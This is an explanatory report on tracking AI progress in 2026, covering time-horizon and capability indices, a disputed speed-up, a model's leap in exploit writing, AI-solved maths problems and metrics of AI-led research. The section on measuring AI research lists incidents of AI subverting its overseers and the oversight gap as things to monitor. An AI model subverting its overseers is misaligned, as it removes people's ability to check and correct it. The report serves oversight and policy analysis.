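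METR also added tasks that can't be graded automatically. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the latest models did better than those of a year earlier. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year before. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

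Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At the new pace, an error of that size would make the working month in the earlier example arrive about four months earlier or later. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and might change the doubling time.

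### A second measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of ability and does not require anyone to time people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it joins benchmarks that different models took in different years. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

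score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The number *α* differs between benchmarks and sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Suppose *α* is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3. An old model with a capability of 1 scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A new model with a capability of 3 scores 88% and 50%. If a third model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, its capability must be 4. Epoch AI can then compare it with any model that has taken only the easy benchmark, because the first two models' scores on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other.

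Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the gaps between capabilities and difficulties matter, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point and used the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. The public index uses a stretched scale with scores well above 100.

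The index agrees fairly well with METR's results. Ho and colleagues predicted a model's horizon in minutes as e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the model's capability on the index. For GPT-5, with a *C* of 2.65, this gives about three hours, which lies between METR's two estimates. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, enough to double the predicted horizon about every four months.

However, a single number can't show each model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. The index can therefore rise because companies concentrate on skills that many benchmarks test. Epoch AI found the clearest recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

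### The disputed speed-up of 2026

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on the index rose 90% faster from April 2024 onwards, around when reasoning models appeared. The analysis includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the speed-up began.

People disagree more about a second speed-up. In August 2026, Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's figures suggested one. Anthropic uses the same method with different data. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

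To look for an acceleration, Anthropic draws two straight lines through its models' scores over time and compares their slopes. The result depends on where the lines meet. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, the rate of progress nearly doubles if the lines meet at Claude Opus 4.5, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If they meet at Claude Opus 4.6, it more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4. The larger figure is based on only two months, from February to April 2026, and one exceptionally strong model could produce it without any lasting change of pace.

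Outsiders could not tell from public evidence whether the change would last. In spring 2026, Todd looked at benchmarks, company revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He found some signs of faster progress, but each had another possible explanation. For example, one strong result might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain.

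Later data made a speed-up more likely but did not settle its size. In its November review of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. A few days later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. The score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called it "just one data point". In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a single large jump with Mythos, combined with progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well.

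If the change began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the public index took about a year to show a result clearly above the old trend. Some delay is unavoidable even with frequent releases. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval that reached 158.4. If progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, the new trend gains only about 1.1 points a month on the old one. The difference takes four months to exceed the 4.4 points of uncertainty above Gemini's score, and then more models have to confirm the change. In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Better estimates help people avoid false alarms, but detecting a change still takes months of data.

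### Ramez Naam's comparison with work inside companies

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how well AI does tasks inside those companies. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate and after an adjustment, Naam put the length of these tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The horizons he derived from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

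Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements. Naam's method gives the best models on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's November update gives 27 hours as the longest *50%* horizon, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If it were a quarter as long, as in the invented example above, the best public model would have an 80% horizon of less than seven hours, and Naam's method would overstate it about fourfold. Correcting for this would still leave a large difference from the companies' own data.

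Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, because employees may ask a model for something nobody could do with the information given. If 15% of requests are like this, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, it can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. Impossible requests could explain much of the gap in levels, but they explain its growth only if their share also grew. People might instead be giving better models harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check this because the company has not published comparable data.

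METR has never presented its horizons as a measure of ordinary office work. It warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most jobs, and that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two that top Epoch's own index, met its standard for employees. Naam is therefore right that a long time horizon does not mean AI can take over a job. But the danger may come from clean tasks. An attacker can easily check whether a program for breaking into a computer works, so METR's tasks may be a better guide to that danger than the average office request. Naam's data are probably the better guide for AI that directs a whole research programme.

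There is also a dispute about whether the growth is exponential, with each doubling taking about as long as the last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at some date. METR does not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown and tiny changes in the data would put the ceiling at very different levels.

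But an exponential curve in minutes does not prove that ability grows exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. METR puts GPT-4 at under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour, so models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But their horizons have kept doubling since then, even though each doubling is harder. The index, which doesn't use task times, also sped up in 2024, so the easier range probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

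In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so claims of exponential growth and of a slowdown both lack a foundation. The objection matters less for a specific warning. If someone has shown that models become dangerous once they can do a certain kind of ten-hour task, people can estimate when models will reach ten hours without deciding whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

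### What outsiders cannot see

METR's tests take at least one or two weeks, and the organisation has too few staff to test every model. It listed Claude Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic announced it. At one point in 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. More money and staff could shorten these delays.

They would not help with models that companies keep to themselves. METR sometimes tests a model before its release, but publishes the horizon only once the model is public. The faster progress is, the more of it a given period of secrecy hides. Suppose a company uses its best model internally for six months before selling it or anything as good. If horizons double every seven months, the internal model's horizon is 1.8 times as long as the best public model's. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 3.2 times as long, or about 86 hours when the public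 figure is 27.

METR's estimate of the disputed speed-up at Anthropic was higher than the company's published one, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to a summary by Globaia. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who forecast AI progress for a living, called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In August one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's review, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027. They had followed the public measurements closely, but needed someone with inside access to find the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

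A speed limit that relied on outside tests would have the same gap. Regulators could stop a company from releasing a model that had improved too fast, but by then the company might have been using it for months to build the next one.

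## Large advances that came while progress was being tracked

METR, Epoch AI and hundreds of forecasters were following AI closely when two large advances arrived in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model that was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software, and from the summer on, AI solved dozens of well-known mathematical problems. If tracking prevents surprise, people who followed the measurements should have expected both advances.

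### The forecasting record

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022.

Later forecasts of benchmark scores were better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

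| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | very hard maths with known answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software bug fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

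The forecasters' largest miss was in cybersecurity. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI thinks many did not extrapolate the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would draw scrutiny. The forecasters also did worse on consequences than on most scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

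Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which also found that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted.

Forecasts for 2026 were not clearly more accurate. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among ten predictions it had made in 2025. Cotra predicted in January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would be 169 at the end of the year. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, about four months ahead of her forecast when measured at the earlier rate of progress, although Epoch AI changed its statistical method that month.

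Professional forecasters made a more avoidable mistake. When the Forecasting Research Institute began the survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expected 3.5. Doubling every seven months would give almost exactly those figures, but the 131-day doubling time in METR's January update would give 5.8 hours. Better measurement could not have helped forecasters who were still using the old trend three months after METR published a new one.

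### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but considered it too dangerous to release to everyone. It gave a few major technology companies access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had anything as capable.

Attackers must find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner has not allowed. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap in both skills. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence for each.

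Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sets of tests, one of them Anthropic's own. But Anthropic's trials on real software found that it could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

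Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI gives two reasons they could have thought so. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. The difference between the models became obvious once researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

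The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so companies were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. An unsaturated benchmark for this skill could have shown whether the new model was better at it, but nobody had one.

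The record of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, supports the sceptics on this point. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked better than earlier tools. Yet METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether discovery has accelerated, counted 36 vulnerabilities reported in curl by June 24, up from nine in all of 2025. People using other tools must have found nearly all of them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which saves the people who check the reports a lot of time.

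### How much warning there was

Public evidence already showed that AI was getting better at cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested models' cyber skills since 2023, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the think tank IAPS, points to sophisticated cyber abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 2025 forecasts had also shown that cyber was the skill where progress was most likely to beat expectations.

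The public did not know how soon the next jump would come. On Epoch AI's trend line, a model as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits would have arrived around November 2026. A company that began preparing when Opus 4.6 was released and relied on that trend would have expected nine months to prepare but had only two. If it needed six months to replace its weakest software, it would have finished four months too late, despite planning for three months to spare.

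Mythos Preview was therefore a surprise mainly because it exceeded what people had extrapolated from earlier models. Harder benchmarks would have settled the argument about its ability sooner, but no test of earlier models could have shown that the next one would be seven months ahead. Only Anthropic could test the new model during development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes the jump partly to developers' renewed ability to build larger models, so advance notice of unusually large training runs might have warned outsiders to distrust the trend.

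Legislators would have been late even if the trend had held, because a response that takes a year is too slow whether they have nine months or two. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview was perhaps the best example of AI's risks becoming undeniable, and he worried that the first policy responses were at least a year behind. He no longer thought transparency laws were enough, and wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

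### What early access achieved

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on June 9, so its partners had a nine-week head start. By their own accounts, they used it well. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models including Mythos Preview did a year's worth of its usual security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers.

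It is harder to show that this prevented attacks. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Compared with the previous six months, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%, while the number known to have been exploited grew by only 10%. That is what one would expect if defenders benefited first. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after someone reports it, so the number exploited could still rise.

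Most organisations were not partners and so lacked access, and a patch protects only those that install it. OpenAI sold a model about as capable as the early version of Mythos Preview, and the start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate its own model. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress mention a US programme that has since given the government access to new models 30 days early. They think such periods are useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch flaws in advance, but that this would be much harder in biology.

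Project Glasswing limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but not how fast Anthropic could improve it. By June the company had Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better. A limit on progress would have had to stop or slow the training of Mythos Preview before anyone had measured what it could do.

### The mathematical results of late 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But Olympiad problems have known answers, so the result did not show that AI could do research.

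Evidence that AI could solve research problems in mathematics came quickly in 2026. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten research problems in a test called First Proof. The journalist Carolyn Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten received a passing grade across four systems. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had solved ten open problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at list prices.

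Then, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% of the results came with a computer-checked proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

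One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie in a strip around that line, but had ruled out only a thin sliver at the strip's edges. The model ruled out a quarter of the strip. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the whole hypothesis with the company's internal models.

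*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and checked when each of the top 100 was resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. AI companies did not choose the list, so they could not fill it with problems their models happened to be good at. The method does favour problems from large fields, and it gives a deep theorem the same weight as a lucky counterexample. But counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the previous decade.

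### Who expected them

Most experts did not expect this. In an early 2026 Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt offered an Olympiad gold medal as a good baseline for what to expect from AI. Cotra predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely she found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Two weeks before OpenAI's release, Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody could predict where mathematics would be even three months later.

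The best attempt to measure the change also underestimated it. On August 14, METR reported that mathematical discovery had accelerated "somewhat". It had checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. Such lists give poor early warning, because if one problem on a list is solved every few years, a change of pace can't be detected until several have been solved.

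METR found no acceleration in matrix multiplication, where researchers try to lower the exponent that describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. Two months after METR's finding appeared, in October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, an improvement 50 times as large as the previous six combined. METR's finding was correct when it appeared, but it did not indicate that such a large advance was coming.

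In August Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician quoted in METR's note, extrapolated from the recent pace and predicted that more than 1,000 conjectures would be settled every month, and at least a million by the end of the year, leaving almost no current question open. He was right about the direction but far off on the amount. He based his estimate on a growth rate rather than on any test of what models could do, and nobody could have used it to plan.

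The public had one useful number in August, when a comment at Understanding AI noted that AI had solved three of the 50 unsolved problems (6%) in a benchmark from Epoch AI, mostly the less interesting ones. In October, OpenAI's fully solved problems were also about 6% of those it had tried. The match is partly luck, since three successes are too few to establish a rate and the two sets of problems differ. It was more surprising than the success rate that OpenAI put 4,000 problems to a new model and that the solved ones included some of the hardest, neither of which outsiders knew in advance.

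This surprise therefore came mostly from information that companies kept private. OpenAI knew how capable its unreleased model was and how many problems it was trying. The comment's author had to guess that Astra's success rate was no more than 1% to 5%. If developers regularly published how many problems they attempted, including failures, people could have seen in August that more results would follow as soon as someone paid for more attempts. In October OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results.

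Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a large AI company. Once the model existed, only a restriction on using it could have prevented the wave of results, because a limit on training new models would have come too late. The stakes were low in this case. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. But a company, or someone who stole a model, could also run it thousands of times to look for ways to break into other people's computers.

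### Steady progress with sudden effects

Both advances looked more sudden than the progress behind them. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox describes Mythos Preview as a dangerous threshold effect. Mowshowitz also thinks the model crossed a threshold, where its cyber skills became frightening, but he thinks it was in line with earlier progress given its size and the time that had passed. His view is compatible with Epoch AI's seven-month figure, because Epoch AI plotted ability against date without adjusting for size.

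Such a threshold can arise in a long task. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, a model must get every step right, and failures at different steps are independent. If *p* is the chance of success at each step, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^20. The attack therefore works about 1% of the time when *p* is 80%, 12% when it is 90%, 36% when it is 95%, and 82% when it is 99%. Someone who measures only single steps would record a rise from 90% to 95% when the success rate of the whole attack had tripled.

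The AI Security Institute's simulated networks contain long chains of this kind. On one network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. A test that records only full successes would have shown zero for every earlier model, however close it came to finishing.

Open problems in mathematics have a different threshold. They are open because people have failed to solve them, so an AI can improve from the level of a schoolchild to that of a professor without solving many. Once it passes the best specialists, at least in some kinds of argument, it can suddenly solve many of them. Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems with known answers, rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later, just as forecasters predicted. But the forecasters could not tell from those scores how many open problems a slightly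 better AI could solve.

A combined index can obscure a jump in one ability even more than a single benchmark can. Suppose cybersecurity makes up a tenth of an index, and a new model is seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity but on trend in everything else. Its overall score would then be about 0.7 months ahead. At 15.5 points a year, that is less than one point, well within the uncertainty of Epoch AI's scores. A speed limit based on the overall index would let such a model through. To catch it, regulators would need to choose the dangerous abilities beforehand and set a separate limit for each.

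Tests that give partial credit can show that a model is nearing a threshold. The AI Security Institute counts how many steps of an attack a model completes, and ExploitBench awards points for 16 abilities that lead up to full control of a program. First Proof similarly gave a view of research ability in mathematics four months before OpenAI's October release. Such tests can show which ability is likely to become usable next, but the scores alone cannot predict the date, which also depends on when a company decides to train a larger model or pay for thousands of attempts.

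## Measuring AI's share of AI research at Anthropic, and METR's check

METR's time horizons cover models that are already on sale. They can't show how much of the work on the next model is done by AI, because the evidence for that is in a company's own records of who wrote the code, what the chips were running and who decided what to try next. During 2026 Anthropic published some of this evidence about itself and let METR examine much more.

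### What companies could count

A model that scores well on research tasks may still speed up a company's research very little. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan and colleagues point out that staff have to fit a model into their existing work, so nobody knows how well benchmark results predict gains in productivity. Most benchmarks also test software engineering and leave out the choice of what to research. Even a perfect test of a model's ability would not show what happens when a company uses the model, such as whether safety teams gain as much as other teams or how many of the model's errors reviewers miss.

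They therefore proposed measures that a company would mostly have to collect itself. The table lists the main ones and how hard they thought each would be to collect.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | whether models could do the work | low |
| Staff surveys | how much faster people think they work, in safety and in other teams | low |
| Controlled trials of people against AI | how much faster the work really goes | high |
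| Number of researchers, use of computing power, share of spending that goes on equipment | whether computers are replacing people | low |
| How researchers spend their time | whether they have moved from doing research to checking it | moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems may do | how much control people have handed over | low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its overseers | whether the systems work against control | moderate |
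| Reviews of past oversight | how many errors the checkers missed | highest |

Any one of these measures can mislead. A company might employ fewer researchers because it is short of money, and staff can misjudge how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If AI takes part in more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is much more worrying than either change alone.

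Several of the measures track the "oversight gap", which is the amount of oversight that research needs minus the amount it gets. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a day that someone should check, and people check 900. The gap is 100. If the agents then double their output and the checkers, with AI's help, check 50% more, the gap grows to 650, even though more changes are being checked. Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves.

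Companies may not want to publish such numbers, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting some of them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A total would protect trade secrets, but it could hide one company that had pulled far ahead, which is the case a government would most want to know about. Outsiders can estimate a few of the measures, such as the number of researchers and the use of computing power, from public sources.

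### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, a few days after its CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. The paper reported how much of the company's AI research was done by AI, how well people oversaw the actions of AI agents, and how the company divided its computing power. Anthropic planned to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor these numbers, which it expected to change if companies agreed on pacing.

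The three metrics describe how Anthropic makes its models, not how capable the models are. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) explains that the first is meant to show when AI stops collaborating with people and starts to lead, for instance by choosing the direction of research. The second matters because agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, which makes their work harder to follow. Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research. It also published its methods so that other companies could produce similar figures.

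Anthropic had its own models rate the company's research and development work. From their ratings, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The August figure made headlines, including *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness, but a constant bias cannot explain the rise. If the models wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people had led, the true share in August would be about 18%. But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when the models found less than 1%. To explain the rise, the error would have to have grown, which could happen if Anthropic switched to a newer model for the ratings or if more of the work became hard to classify. For example, when Claude carries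 out every step of a project but a person makes one crucial choice, a rater could reasonably say that either led. People who don't know the models' answers could rate a sample of the same work to show how large the problem is.

The 26% also does not measure how fast research is going. If we treat it as a share of the old workload, and assume that Claude does its part instantly while everything else continues at its old pace, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For research as a whole to go twice as fast, the other 74% would have to go at least 1.5 times as fast. Most of a doubling would therefore have to come from speeding up work that people still lead with AI's help, which this measure leaves out.

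Two figures are also too few to establish a trend. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. If February's share was 1%, a straight line through the two figures reaches 90% around the end of 2027, close to his result. The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 90% in February 2027.

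Anthropic had already published one internal test of how well Claude chooses what to do next, a skill that public benchmarks don't measure. Its researchers took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's next step with the one a human researcher had chosen. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's judgement was as good as the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Only a company with detailed records of its own research can run a test like this. The test covers only single steps, and a researcher who chooses each step well can still spend months on the wrong project.

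### What staff surveys can show

Before METR came to Anthropic, much of the public evidence about the speed of AI development consisted of employees' opinions. When Anthropic prepared its February 2026 report on the risks its models pose, it could no longer learn much from its tests of research ability because the models had saturated them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

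METR did not think this was enough. Its review (METR, 2026) criticised the sample size and the survey's wording, and cited its earlier research on how badly people estimate the effect of AI on their work. When METR compared such estimates with measured times in early 2025, people had overestimated the effect by 40 percentage points on average. METR also thought the report concentrated on whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers and overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal long before that.

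Even an accurate survey leaves the problem of converting personal productivity into faster progress. In April, Anthropic published a survey result suggesting that Claude Mythos Preview made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what exactly the question had been and how long people had spent answering it, and disputed how Anthropic had converted the answer into overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, uses a simple model for this conversion:

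software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so four times as much labour with the same computers gives only about 2.1 times as much progress, which is still a very large effect. If the survey was right, Anthropic's software was already improving at about double speed in April. Otherwise, readers could learn little from the number the company published.

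### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 replaced these opinions with much broader evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators, whose combined time came to about two and a half full-time jobs, were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also lists data on each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use the company's internal systems or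 its unreleased models.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic while the two organisations were in contact, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

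Including unreleased models raised this estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump with Mythos Preview, with the same pace of progress before and after it, could explain the results for released models, but that including the unreleased ones rules this out.

The estimate also depends on how METR calculated it. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR said this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Because the estimate is a ratio, an error in the old speed matters as much as an error in the new one. A pace of 29 points a year, roughly dprkay's estimate of the recent trend, is 1.9 times an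 old pace of 15 but only 1.4 times an old pace of 21.

METR listed other reasons it could be wrong. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. On the other hand, AI may be closer to automating the research than the scores suggest. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, and METR was unsure how closely progress on tasks with clear answers matches progress on the messier work of the wider economy.

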